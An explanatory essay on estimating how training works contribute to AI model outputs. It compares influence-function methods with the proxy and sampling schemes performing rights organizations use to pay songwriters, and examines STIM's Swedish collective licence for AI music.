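# Attributing a model's outputs to training data when exact accounting is infeasible

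## What it means to attribute an output to training data, and why it cannot be done exactly

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to a model's output. An example can be a song, a news article or a single sentence, and an output can be a generated melody or one word of a chatbot's reply. Statisticians studied an early form of the problem in the 1970s, asking how far a single data point could shift a fitted model. It is now a question of money and responsibility, because companies sell the output of models they trained on millions of works by other people.

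The music business has long dealt with a milder version of this problem. Performing rights organizations (PROs) license the public performance of songs and distribute the fees to songwriters and publishers. Some of those fees come from bars and shops that keep no record of what they play, though each still played a definite list of songs. An AI model's output has no such list behind it. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training data. Because every work changes the same parameters, we have to define "contributed" before we can measure what one song contributed.

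### The counterfactual definition

The usual answer is a counterfactual: what would the model have produced without this work? Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, a proposal for paying musicians whose recordings train AI, write it as a difference between two models:

I(m, x) = f(x, model trained on all data) − f(x, model trained without m)

Here m is one training work, x is the output in question, and I(m, x) is the leave-one-out influence of m on x. The function f is the log-likelihood of x, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model, given the user's prompt, generates exactly that output. Both models score the same finished output, and the influence is the log-likelihood under the model trained with m minus the log-likelihood under the model trained without it. An influence of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the model was twice as likely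 to generate x with m in its training data as without it. An influence of zero means that m made no difference, and a negative influence means that m made the output less likely.

A model that writes music note by note multiplies one probability per note to get the probability of a passage. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the influence of a training work m on the passage's log-likelihood is exactly the sum of its influences on the notes. This helps when a user keeps only eight bars of a generated piece, because we can add up the influences on just those notes. The combined influence of several training works, however, is generally not the sum of their separate influences, which is one reason exact accounting fails.

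### Why exact accounting fails

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation, since the definition requires retraining the model once for each work. One of the song collections that Deng and colleagues used holds 28,000 pieces, so a full account for that modest model would take 28,000 extra training runs. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls the direct calculation infeasible for large language models. Even a spot check described in *LoRIF* (2026), for just 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards, took 2,550 training runs.

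Most of those runs were repetitions with a new random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The repetitions were necessary because retraining on identical data gives a different model, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses. Each f in the formula is therefore a distribution of possible values, and removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts it. The difference between one model trained with the work and one trained without it is mostly due to chance.

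How much a model's outputs depend on the random seed used in training varies from model to model. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) trained models on many random subsets of a training set, several times per subset, and separated the variance due to the seed from the variance due to the data. The seed variance was 3.43 times the data variance for an image classifier, and 0.19 and 0.39 times for two language models. These ratios compare the seed's effect with the effect of swapping whole subsets of the data, and a single work has a far smaller effect than a whole subset.

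Averaging over many seeds gives a stable answer but takes more compute. It also defines influence as a change in the average prediction, a choice people may not notice they are making. In a small regression exercise, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from one run to the next. Under this definition, that point was barely influential.

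Works also interact, so their separate influences may not add up to their joint effect. Suppose a training set holds two nearly identical recordings of a song. If either one is removed, the model still learns the same thing from the other, so each has a leave-one-out influence close to zero. These influences sum to almost nothing, even though removing both recordings may make the output far less likely. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, describe the same possibility for any cluster of similar examples. If an output instead depends on two works in combination, removing either one destroys it, so each gets full credit and the credits sum to more than their joint effect. Even with enough computing power to measure the effect of every possible group by retraining, somebody would still have to choose a rule for dividing each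 joint effect among the group's members.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Datamodels* (2022) reports an experiment that gave each training image a single score and predicted an image classifier's output by adding up the scores of the images in its training set. On fresh random halves of the data, the sums almost perfectly matched the true outputs when these were averaged over 100 models per half. That is strong evidence that simple addition can work. But a random half seldom leaves out every member of a cluster. For ten similar songs, this happens about one time in a thousand. An artist who withdraws a catalogue, meaning all the works that one payee controls, removes the whole cluster at once.

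### The influence function

Since nobody can retrain once per work, researchers estimate the result of doing so. The best-known tool is the influence function, a formula that estimates leave-one-out influence from gradients, without retraining:

I(m, x) ≈ −(1/n) × output gradient × inverse Hessian × training gradient

Here n is the number of training works, and the formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient gives, for each parameter, how quickly the loss on m would rise if that parameter increased slightly, which measures the pull of m on the model. The Hessian describes how such slopes change as the parameters move, which is the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. Its inverse converts the pull of m into the parameter change caused by removing m. The parameters move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat and very little where it curves sharply.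 The output gradient converts that movement into a change in the log-likelihood of x.

A toy case illustrates the middle step. The model is a single number, fitted to 100 measurements by minimizing half the squared error, so it equals their average, say 5. If we remove a measurement of 15, whose training gradient is 5 − 15 = −10, and the Hessian is 1, the predicted shift is −10/100, which gives a new average of 4.9. The true new average is 485/99, or about 4.899. The formula is slightly off because it extends the slope at the current value in a straight line, but the error is trivial when removing one example in a hundred.

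Neural networks break the assumptions that make this easy. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point to which training always returns, but a neural network has many points that are about equally good, and retraining from scratch can end at a different one. It also assumes that training has converged, but developers usually stop earlier, so part of any change after retraining comes from the extra training rather than from m. Finally, it assumes an invertible Hessian with upward curvature in every direction. Where the loss is perfectly flat, the formula would move the parameters infinitely far. Engineers therefore add a small constant to the curvature, called damping, which makes the inversion possible and also keeps the estimate close to the original model. The Hessian's size is a separate problem. For a model with a billion parameters, it has a billion times a billion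 entries, so practical methods such as TRAK and LoGra compress the gradients first.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They deleted random training examples one at a time from the data of five small networks that read handwritten digits, then retrained from scratch. The rank correlations between the estimates and the retraining results ranged from −0.08 to 0.12, about what guessing would give. The researchers then compared the estimates with the effect of adjusting the finished network to fit the deleted example less well while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they had been. Those correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.99. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate something real, but that it differs from the effect of retraining.

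Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret such failures differently. "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy," they write, because one example's effect is so small compared with the seed's that a handful of retrainings cannot reveal it, however good the estimate. They also derive the influence function without assuming a single minimum, as the limit of tracking one example's effect through a long training run. *LoRIF* gives this interpretation some support. In its GPT2-small check, with 50 seeds averaged, LoGra's scores for individual examples correlated with true retraining at about 0.36. This does not settle the dispute, since the model and method differ from those in the digit experiments, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the formula is unrelated to leave-one-out.

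*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) sensibly concludes from this literature that the target of attribution should be kept separate from its approximation. A songwriter could reasonably ask what a model would produce if their song had never been in the training data, or what it would produce if someone edited the song out of the finished model. The answers can differ, and the songwriter probably means the first question.

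### Checking an estimate against retraining

When exact influences can't be computed, the standard way to check an estimate is the retraining correlation, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023) as the linear datamodeling score. A tester draws random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a new model on each. For a chosen output x, the tester measures f on each new model. The attribution method predicts that value by adding up the scores of the works in the subset. The tester then ranks the subsets by measured value and by predicted value, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. The final score is the average of this correlation over several outputs. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough, which is far fewer than one per work but still far too many for a frontier model.

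A correlation of 1 means that the predictions put every subset in the right order, and a correlation of 0 means that they carry no information about the order. The best correlation that Deng and colleagues measured on a music model was roughly 0.4, which is informative but quite weak. If predictions and measurements follow a joint bell curve, as Vary and colleagues found they approximately do, a correlation of 0.4 means that about 64 times in 100, the predictions correctly identify which of two random subsets makes the output more likely. Random guessing would be right 50 times in 100.

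The test itself may account for some of the weakness, however. Seed noise in the retrained models pulls the correlation toward 0 even when the estimate is perfect. According to Vary and colleagues, this noise shrinks the true correlation by a factor of √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of seed variance to data variance and R is the number of retrainings per subset. With the image classifier's ratio of 3.43, a perfect estimate would score a little under 0.5 with one retraining per subset and about 0.75 with five. With the language models' lower ratios, it would score above 0.8 even with one. A published correlation of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the retraining was.

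### Order and size, noise and bias

A rank correlation also ignores the size of the scores. With 28,000 songs, omitting the factor 1/n from the influence function makes every score 28,000 times too large but leaves the ranking unchanged. Calibration means that attribution scores have the right size, not only the right order. Koh and colleagues removed groups of up to a quarter of the training data for simple linear classifiers. Predicted and actual effects had rank correlations between 0.8 and 1.0, but the predictions were mostly too small, sometimes by a lot. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in a music model, where two methods with matching rank correlations differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000.

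When a fixed sum is divided in proportion to attribution scores, an error that scales every score by the same factor doesn't change anyone's share, because the factor cancels. The shares are wrong if the factor varies, for example if one catalogue's score is half of what it should be and another's is a tenth.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that TRAK's approximations can scramble the exact ranking of training examples while still separating strongly influential examples from weak ones. The main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many modern networks, but it is still useful to know that a method can reliably identify the most influential examples without reliably ordering the 40th and 50th.

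Errors can also be divided into noise, which averages out over many measurements, and bias, which does not. The seed is a source of noise. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence functions, TRAK and a related method called TracIn give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes, and averaging over several models reduces the inconsistency. The underestimates that Koh and colleagues found are bias, and so is a score that has the wrong sign on every run.

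Averaging errors over many outputs removes less noise than the number of outputs suggests if they all come from one trained model. A million songs generated by one model share the random effects of a single training run, so their errors are correlated, as Vary and colleagues point out. Noise can also cause bias. In the retraining correlation, seed effects that average to zero always shift the result in the same direction. Testing more subsets does not remove this bias, but training at least twice on each subset lets the tester estimate the noise from the disagreement between runs and subtract it.

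### Payment, audit and accountability

People want attribution for at least three purposes, and they are not asking for the same thing.

When attribution is used for payment, the aim is to decide what share of a month's revenue each payee should get. The unit is usually a catalogue, and its contribution is totalled over everything the model generated that month. Zhang and colleagues accordingly define a creator's true attribution as the difference that the creator's whole catalogue makes to the platform's outputs over a billing period.

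An audit starts from something a model did, such as repeating a false claim or giving dangerous advice, and the auditor looks for the training examples behind it. As Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) spell out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, this search implies a prediction that a model trained without those examples would no longer show the behaviour. The auditor only needs to know which examples to inspect or remove, and doesn't have to divide money among them or account for the rest of the training set.

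Accountability questions concern a particular developer and often a particular work, such as whether a company trained on a certain book and whether an output derives from it. Deng and colleagues explain that US courts traditionally consider two things in a copyright infringement case, access to the original and substantial similarity to it. Courts have mostly relied on perceived similarity, which is how alike two works seem to a listener or to software that imitates a listener. Leave-one-out influence bears instead on access, because it concerns whether the work played any part in producing the output, which a song can do without sounding anything like the result.

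## How performing rights organizations pay for music that nobody logged

Congress extended musical copyright to public performances in 1897, but the University of Oregon's *Performance Rights* recounts that this gave composers no practical way to collect payment. A songwriter could not visit every dance hall in the country. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) began in 1914 with a plan to sell each venue one licence on behalf of all its members. Its main rival, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), followed in 1939. Two smaller performing rights organizations, SESAC and Global Music Rights (GMR), make up the rest of the established American market.

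Performing rights organizations mostly sell blanket licences, which permit the use of a whole repertoire for one fee. *Comments of Broadcast Music, Inc* (2025), a filing with the US Copyright Office, puts BMI's repertoire at over 22 million works. Large commercial users often pay a percentage of their revenue, and most others pay a flat fee, which for a bar is often just over a dollar a day. The amount depends on the bar's capacity, how often it has music, and whether the music comes from a jukebox, a karaoke machine or a band, but not on which songs the bar plays or how many.

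The bar also doesn't have to record which songs it plays. BMI says this is a large part of the licence's appeal to small businesses, but admits that it therefore has no data on what they played. The PRO is left holding songwriters' money without a list of the songs that earned it.

### Census, sample and proxy

PROs fill the gap with three kinds of data, which ASCAP (2025) sets out in its own filing with the Copyright Office.

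Performing rights organizations (PROs) can take a census, or complete count, of streamed music because streaming services send them files listing every song they played. BMI now processes data on more than two trillion performances a year. For television, ASCAP buys schedules and matches each programme to its cue sheet, a minute-by-minute list of the music in it. For radio, it buys data from companies whose software recognizes recordings by their sound. Decades ago, it paid people to listen and log the songs on paper.

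A sample is a count of some performances, chosen to represent all performances of that kind. ASCAP's samples cover every time of day, every region and every size of licensee. Even a small sample of radio consists of songs that stations actually played.

In proxy distribution, a performing rights organization (PRO) divides the fees from unlogged uses of music according to data on other uses, such as radio play. ASCAP does this with the fees from bars, restaurants, shops, museums, gyms and roller rinks.

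ASCAP chooses among the three methods mostly by cost. It takes a census when good data costs a small enough percentage of the fees from that kind of use, samples when a census would cost too much, and uses a proxy when even a sample would. For live music, ASCAP collects set lists from the higher-grossing tours and festivals and from some well-known venues. It also follows the artists who appear at those events to their smaller shows. If a band opens for a famous act and later plays a small club, ASCAP will look for the club set list too, but the survey leaves out a band that plays the same club the next night without that connection.

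### Where one bar's fee goes

A bar owner might play songs from a phone during the week, hire a local band on Saturdays, and pay BMI $1.10 a day, or about $400 a year. If the bar only played radio or television, it might owe nothing, because American law exempts many small businesses that play broadcasts. If the owner subscribed to a commercial background music service, the service would cover the fee for the recorded music and could report the songs. This owner does neither, so BMI receives the $400 without learning which songs were played.

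BMI combines the money with fees from its hundreds of thousands of other "general licensees". BMI's *Royalty Policy Manual* (2025) says that where performance data is missing or incomplete, BMI may divide the fees according to performances from other sources of its choice that have enough data. In its filing, BMI names broadcast radio, streaming services and live concerts among these sources.

BMI also uses some of its general licensing income to pay bonuses for popular songs. A song that commercial radio plays more than 95,000 times in a quarter qualifies for the Hit Song Bonus, whose funds include general licensing income, according to the BMI manual. Bonuses for the most-streamed songs, and for the most-played songs on the satellite radio service SiriusXM, also come from a general licensing pool and not from the services themselves. According to the manual, this has been industry practice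 since BMI opened.

These bonuses are hard to defend as estimates of what bars play. If BMI used radio as a proxy, a song with 1% of radio plays would get 1% of the bar money. Under the bonus rule, a song with 94,000 plays gets nothing from the bonus fund, while one with 96,000 gets a share. BMI chose to reward hits, and better data about bars would not change that choice.

Once BMI has assigned an amount to a song, half normally goes to the writers and half to the publishers. If a song earns $10 from the pool and has two equal writers, each writer gets $2.50. BMI pays quarterly, and the minimum for direct deposit is $2, so $2.50 is enough to be paid out. A writer who prefers cheques has to accumulate $250, or $25 in the August round.

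The Saturday band might get some of the bar's $400. Its members can register their songs with BMI and upload their set lists to BMI Live, a program that pays for small shows. If they don't, they will get money only if their songs are played on the radio, on streaming services or in some other source that BMI counts.

ASCAP similarly distributes fees from bars and hotels according to radio and television broadcasts of the same songs, and gives extra credits to the songs that radio plays most, according to an explainer by HowStuffWorks. ASCAP stresses that it gives one performance of an unknown writer's song the same value as one performance of a chart-topper's in the same medium. This rule is fair for performances that ASCAP knows about, but it doesn't help the writer of a song performed only in bars that nobody surveys.

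Some societies call proxy distribution "distribution by analogy", a term that also appears in a Swedish licence for AI music. The name is helpful because it draws attention to how good the analogy is. In Britain, PRS for Music's *PRS distribution policy* deals separately with recorded music in pubs, shops and restaurants, and has a further scheme for gigs and clubs. Separating venues lets a society look for a closer match for each type, instead of using one general mix of radio and streaming data for all of them. Jukebox data, for instance, is probably a better guide to pubs than to shoe shops.

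### What the PROs told the Copyright Office

In September 2024 three members of the US House of Representatives asked the Copyright Office to examine the PROs, including how accurately they pay lesser-known artists. The Office invited comments and received more than 5,000, over 4,600 of them nearly identical letters from ASCAP songwriters. On 20 November 2025 it sent Congress a summary (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025), which, according to its covering letter, gives the commenters' views and not the Office's own recommendations. The statements below therefore come from interested parties, and the Office made no finding on whether any PRO divides its money accurately.

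Every PRO that answered the question about gaps in the data said it uses proxy or survey data to some extent. That includes the four established PROs and a newer one, AllTrack. GMR said that its contracts require licensees to supply usage data, but that it still uses proxies where getting the data isn't feasible.

Performing rights organizations make much the same case about small venues. ASCAP says that surveying live music in small bars and clubs is "economically impractical" because each pays so little, and that bars, restaurants and hotels with live music provide a very small percentage of its revenue. BMI likewise says that general licences are a small portion of its revenue, and that the users who supply data account for the vast majority.

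If 10% of a PRO's revenue comes from unlogged uses and the proxy sends half of that money to the wrong people, 5% of the PRO's total payments are wrong. A typical songwriter, with some streaming, radio and bar plays, might never notice the error, but one who is heard only in bars would notice immediately.

The PROs also say their proxies are good. BMI argues that the growth of streaming has made its data closely approximate the "mix of established and up-and-coming songwriters" whose music bars are likely to feature. GMR told the Office that its proxy distributions reflect the structure and underlying patterns of the data they replace. Neither claim can be checked without data from the bars, which the PROs lack.

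BMI's claim is also weaker than it first appears. Up-and-coming songwriters might get 20% of plays both in bars and on streaming services, but the ones played in bars might not be the ones streamed. The proxy would then pay the right amount to up-and-coming songwriters as a group and the wrong amount to nearly every one of them. CribNote Entertainment, a small company, defended proxies more modestly, telling the Office that a proxy isn't exact but captures current trends in music, which seems to me about right as a description.

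### Two kinds of error

Samples and proxies both give wrong answers, but they go wrong differently, and a little arithmetic shows how much this matters.

Suppose a PRO could draw 10,000 performances at random from all the music played in bars, and divided $1 million according to what it found. If a song's true share of plays is p, the standard error of its estimated share, meaning the typical size of the chance error, is

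√(p × (1 − p) / 10,000)

For a song with a 1% share, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, or 10% of the share. The song is due $10,000, and about two times in three its payment will be between $9,000 and $11,000.

For a song with a 0.01% share, the standard error is about 0.01 percentage points, as large as the share itself. On average the sample contains one performance of this song, and the chance that it contains none is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or 37%. The song is due $100, but it gets nothing 37% of the time, $100 another 37% of the time, and $200 or more the rest of the time.

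Payments this erratic are hard to live on, but the error is random. The payments average $100, so over enough quarters the songwriter gets roughly the right total. Bringing the error down to 10% would take 100 such samples, which is 25 years of quarterly payments, or a single sample of a million performances. A publisher who owns 100 songs of this size has a 1% share in total, and if people play the songs independently of one another, the publisher's error is 10% in a single quarter.

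Live bands are harder to sample because their songs come in sets. Suppose the 10,000 sampled performances come from 500 nights of 20 songs each, and a band that plays only its own material accounts for 0.01% of all nights. The sample misses the band 95% of the time. Otherwise, the band receives $2,000 instead of $100. This fits ASCAP's warning that even the best sample of live music in bars would probably miss an unacceptable number of performances.

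A proxy causes a different problem, which is bias. Suppose the PRO divides the same $1 million by radio play, and a song has 2% of radio plays but only 0.5% of bar plays. It gets $20,000 when it should get $5,000. Counting every play on every station in the country wouldn't fix this, because the $15,000 error comes from the difference between what radio stations and bars play. The error doesn't average out over the years either.

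The extra $15,000 comes from songs that are more popular in bars than on the radio. At the extreme, a song that local bands play every weekend but no station ever plays earns nothing for as long as the proxy is used. Under sampling, payments to the writer of a rare song depended on chance but were correct on average.

A modest sample of the plays being paid for can therefore give a more accurate estimate than a complete count of plays somewhere else. With a sample of 10,000 bar performances, the estimate for the song with 0.5% of bar plays would typically be off by about $700, compared with $15,000 using perfect radio data.

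The argument against sampling the bars is that a survey costs money and a more accurate division doesn't make the pool any bigger. Suppose the survey costs $300,000, leaving $700,000 to distribute. The radio hit's payment falls from $20,000 to about $3,500, and a song with 0.01% of bar plays and no radio plays goes from nothing to an average of $70. Songwriters as a group lose $300,000, but some of them gain, so they would disagree about whether the survey is worth it. Calling it "economically impractical" partly hides this, because that judgment is based on comparing the cost of the data with total fees and not with the size of the errors.

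A PRO could remove some of the bias at a fraction of the cost by surveying bars once every few years and using the results to reweight its radio data. Individual songs come and go too fast for such a survey to correct their shares, but it could show that bars play, say, twice as much country music as the radio mix implies, or five times as much music by local writers.

### Do local songwriters lose out?

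The National Independent Venue Association (NIVA) complained to the Copyright Office that proxies favour the most commercially successful songwriters, and that small venues subsidize a pool that leaves out the people who perform there. It cited its own unpublished study, which found that performers had written 94% of the songs they played in small venues, and said that many of these performers belong to no PRO. The consultancy Sound Music Cities separately estimated, from surveys of musicians in several US cities, that 45 to 60% of local creators have no PRO.

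I would put limited weight on the 94%. The study is unpublished, so outsiders can't examine how NIVA chose the venues or counted the songs, and NIVA's members pay the fees. BMI says music users raise these concerns as a pretext for paying less. The figure also describes only live performances at small venues, while ASCAP points out that the fee from a bar with live music also covers its playlists and karaoke. But the direction of the bias is hard to dispute, because songs by unsigned local bands make up much more of the music at venues that hire them than on the radio.

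The complaint mixes two problems, however. Better data would help songwriters who belong to a PRO but lose money under the proxy because they get no radio play, but the PRO would still pay nothing to songwriters who belong to no PRO, because it doesn't represent them. If a perfect log of Saturday night showed that the venue had performed those songwriters' work, it would be evidence that the venue may be overpaying for its licence, which could be remedied by a lower fee or by more songwriters joining.

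The PROs and their allies have three main replies, and the most convincing is cost. ASCAP says sampling would require persuading a representative set of bars across the country to install equipment, making sure they keep it switched on and don't tamper with it, and recognizing live songs through the noise of a crowd. CribNote Entertainment told the Office that audio recognition would probably cost a business more than its PRO fees, which is easy to believe when those fees are a dollar a day. The National Music Publishers' Association added that every dollar spent on administration leaves less for songwriters and publishers, so they should decide how much to spend. ASCAP argues that if the law required PROs to survey small venues, the venues should pay for the technology and submit the data.

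The PROs' second method is self-reporting. ASCAP's OnStage program pays all the ASCAP writers and publishers of the songs on a submitted set list, including those who didn't submit it. BMI says BMI Live has paid royalties on nearly a million performances. SESAC reports more than 17,000 set lists a year. These programs address the bias directly because they record what people played in the places the proxy gets wrong.

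Self-reporting programs only help musicians who use them. The National Independent Talent Organization told the Office that artists find the process too cumbersome for what it pays. ASCAP says that one show at a venue paying a few dollars a day will earn "quite small" royalties. Songwriter Richard Paul said that ASCAP pays for the set lists he submits even though he has never had a big hit. But he said it doesn't pass them on to BMI when his co-writers belong there. Self-reporting also doesn't help a songwriter when a bar owner plays their record, because the songwriter doesn't know it happened.

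The last reply is that songwriters have agreed to these distribution rules. ASCAP's members elect the board that writes its rules, and a songwriter who dislikes them can join another PRO. SESAC also argues that songwriters have this choice. No regulator sets the rules, and ASCAP doesn't want one to.

If members knowingly accept a crude rule because running a better one would use up their royalties, outsiders have little reason to object. But their agreement makes the division legitimate without making it accurate, and the people with the strongest complaint have the least say. Switching PROs doesn't help much because every established PRO uses proxies, and a songwriter who belongs to no PRO has no vote.

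### Could the same system pay for AI?

Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue in *Collective Management* that it could. Daniel Gervais is a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Erin Finlay is a lawyer in private practice. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences for text, including for AI uses, hosts the paper on its website.

Gervais and Finlay start from transaction costs. When a use involves very many works, owners and users, negotiating each permission costs more than the permission is worth, so people either give up on the use or go ahead without paying. Collecting societies solved this for radio stations and photocopiers by pooling rights and selling access to the pool. AI training poses the same problem on a larger scale, since a developer may want to use millions of books. Gervais and Finlay say the courts won't settle the matter soon, because more than 50 American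 lawsuits were pending in October 2025 and no ruling will bind other countries. Big owners can negotiate for themselves, as News Corp and the *Financial Times* did with OpenAI. For everybody else, they recommend voluntary collective licences.

Some of these licences already exist. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, list examples from the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and Japan. Both work for the international federation of societies that license the copying of text and images, so they too have a stake in the answer. Most of the licences they describe let a company's staff use published material with AI tools internally, for example to have a chatbot summarise an article. Licences to train models for public use are newer. They say that no new operational model has emerged for AI and that societies are extending their existing ones.

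I think the argument succeeds for collecting the money. BMI insists that a bar owes its fee whether or not BMI pays the "correct" songwriter, and the same could hold for AI. A developer can agree with a society on a price for a repertoire and start paying before anyone knows how to attribute a single output, so the lack of perfect attribution would be a poor reason to pay nobody.

Gervais and Finlay write that societies may need to adapt their databases "to track and allocate uses by LLMs" (large language models). They include this in a short list of technical adjustments, but dividing the money is a much bigger problem than that, and how big depends on what "use" means.

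Some AI uses are easy to count. When an employee pastes an article into a chatbot, software can log it, just as a streaming service logs a play. A developer can also record which works went into a training set. But how much each work contributed to a model's output leaves no record, which makes it hard for a collecting society to pay on that basis.

Anyone sitting in a bar could write down the songs it plays. PROs don't collect this information because they have decided it costs too much, but if they doubted their proxy, they could hire people to log the songs in 500 bars and compare. The influence of training data on a model's output can't be observed this way. Measuring it requires a comparison with a model trained without that data, which nobody has trained, and retraining a large model is too expensive.

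A performing rights organization that samples 10,000 performances in bars learns exactly which songs were played, but if it samples 10,000 songs from a music generator, it still has to estimate which training works contributed to each one. Those estimates can be biased, as a proxy can. If they give one catalogue half the credit it deserves, sampling 10 million outputs instead of 10,000 won't correct the error.

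A defender of collective management could answer that collecting societies already distribute money for uses nobody observes. Gervais and Finlay give the example of private copying. Some countries charge a levy on blank discs and phone storage to compensate rights holders for copies people make at home, which no society could monitor. This is a closer precedent than the bar, and it shows that unobserved uses need not go unpaid. Still, a society can ask a few thousand households what they copied, but a survey of a music generator's users couldn't reveal which recordings shaped its output, because the users don't know.

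The bar precedent is reassuring partly because proxies cover only a small part of the PROs' income. In the example above, a proxy that misdirected half of the unlogged money affected only 5% of total payments. If an AI licence divided all of its revenue by proxy, the same proxy would misdirect 50%.

The parties could give up on measuring influence and agree on a simple rule, such as equal pay per work or pay in proportion to streaming plays. Many PRO rules are no more principled than that, as the Hit Song Bonus shows. But equal pay per work would reward people for registering fabricated catalogues, and streaming plays measure popularity with listeners, which may have little to do with what a model learned from a recording.

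A society could try to measure that last gap on a small model, where retraining is affordable, and correct its payments for it. This would again be distribution by analogy, because the society would have to assume that the gap is the same in the large commercial model.

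## The Swedish collective licence for AI music

STIM, the Swedish music rights society, represents more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers. In September 2025 it launched a licence for companies that train music generators. The licence pays for a work's influence on a generator's output where STIM thinks that influence can be measured, and otherwise uses something easier to count. *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, a statement on the website of CISAC, the international confederation of such societies, presents the licence as a blueprint for other countries.

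### Who takes part and what the AI company pays

The licence covers much less music than STIM's membership suggests. Desmarais, in *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*, reported that STIM had signed on behalf of 100,000 artists, but STIM says the first version includes only works by songwriters and publishers who agreed when asked individually. The licence started with recordings from rights holders in a collection called Cora Music.

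These rights holders own both the songs and the recordings, so STIM doesn't have to separate what a generator took from each. A generator might pick up a melody, which belongs to the songwriter, or a drum sound, which belongs to the owner of the recording. Other members can't join yet. If the licence opens to them, they will need permission from every co-writer and from the owner of the recording, according to STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included*.

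The first licensee is Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. Gozzi (2025), in *STIM and GenAI Licensing*, a presentation by STIM's head of business development, lists three payments that a licensee makes:

- a fixed fee each time it trains a model
- a share of what users pay for the AI service
- a share of what the generated songs earn elsewhere, for example on streaming services

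STIM's public descriptions don't include the amounts. Both a new version of the model and further training of the old one need a new licence.

Charging for outputs needs justification because a generated song may not copy anything. STIM argues that the influence of the original works remains in the output "in a new form", so their owners deserve part of the output's earnings. A court might not accept this argument under copyright law. The blog Musicologize points out that a detector can rate a track as 4% Billy Joel even when the track doesn't infringe any copyright. But Songfox agreed by contract to pay, so STIM doesn't need to prove that each song infringes.

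The contract also requires the AI company to label its songs as AI-generated and make sure that they don't erode the royalties paid for conventional music, according to STIM's *License for AI services*. Using the songs in large advertising campaigns, television, radio or film requires a separate agreement. The company must also hire an attribution provider that STIM approves, and send STIM analyses of which works influenced the output and how much. STIM's preferred provider is Sureel, a startup founded in 2022.

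### How STIM divides the money

STIM uses different rules for training money and output money. It divides the training fee equally among all the works in the licence. Suppose the licence covers 1,000 works and the company pays 200,000 kronor for a training run (both figures are invented). Each work gets 200 kronor, even if the model learned nothing from it, and someone who owns 50 works gets 10,000 kronor.

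This rule requires only a list of works, not attribution. STIM invites each participant, which should keep owners from padding the list with worthless songs for now, but a licence open to anyone would need another way to prevent this.

Output money is divided according to attribution. If the rights holders' share for one month is 100,000 kronor and the provider attributes 3% of that month's output to one song, that song's rights holders get 3,000 kronor. Someone still has to decide how much each output counts. A subscriber may generate 40 songs, delete 39 and put one on a streaming service, and STIM doesn't explain whether the deleted songs count when the subscription money is divided.

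Where attribution "does not provide a reliable basis", STIM distributes the output money by analogy, based on how the AI service used the works in its training data. This is proxy distribution with training records in place of radio play. Unlike radio data, these records don't favour hits, but two songs that a model processed equally often may still have influenced its output by very different amounts.

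If the service trained on each of the 1,000 works equally often, the fallback presumably gives each work an equal share, as the training rule does. The song in the example would then get 100 kronor instead of 3,000. Several firms, including LANDR and Lemonaide, already split money in proportion to each owner's contribution to the dataset, according to *How music AI attribution actually works* by the music research company Water & Music. STIM's licence would work similarly under the fallback.

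A lot of money therefore depends on who decides that attribution is unreliable, and on what evidence. STIM's published rules don't set a threshold for reliability, such as a minimum retraining correlation. Rights holders are unlikely to agree on one after the scores come in. If a few songs take most of the attributed money, the owners of most other songs would earn more under an equal split, however accurate the scores are.

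STIM could also divide half the money by attribution and half equally, which would give the song 1,550 kronor. It could then increase the share divided by attribution as evidence for the scores accumulates. This would limit the damage from bad scores while still using whatever information they contain. A separate calculation would determine how precise the scores must be for paying by them to make sense at all.

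STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and at first requires monthly analyses from licensees so that it can evaluate the technology. This is hard to reconcile with the launch statement, which said that each output "can be traced back" to the works that influenced it and that revenues would be auditable in real time. The more cautious description is more reliable, because an auditor can check that Songfox paid according to Sureel's percentages without learning whether the percentages are right.

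The monthly analyses are similarly limited, because they can reveal noise but not bias. Noise would show up as, for example, a share that jumps from 3% to 0.2% and back while the model and its users' requests stay much the same.

### What Sureel has disclosed about its method

*Model-based attribution for content generated by an artificial intelligence (AI)* (Aykut and Kuhn, 2024), a US patent that belongs to Sureel, whose founder is Tamay Aykut, describes a training process in which a server selects one creator from many, then selects works by that creator to train on. *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, highlights the patent's "static attribution vectors". A vector is a list of numbers, here presumably one per creator, and a static one would stay the same whatever the user asks for. Such a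 list could record what each creator contributed to the model as a whole, but the attribution would be the same for a generated ballad as for a generated techno track.

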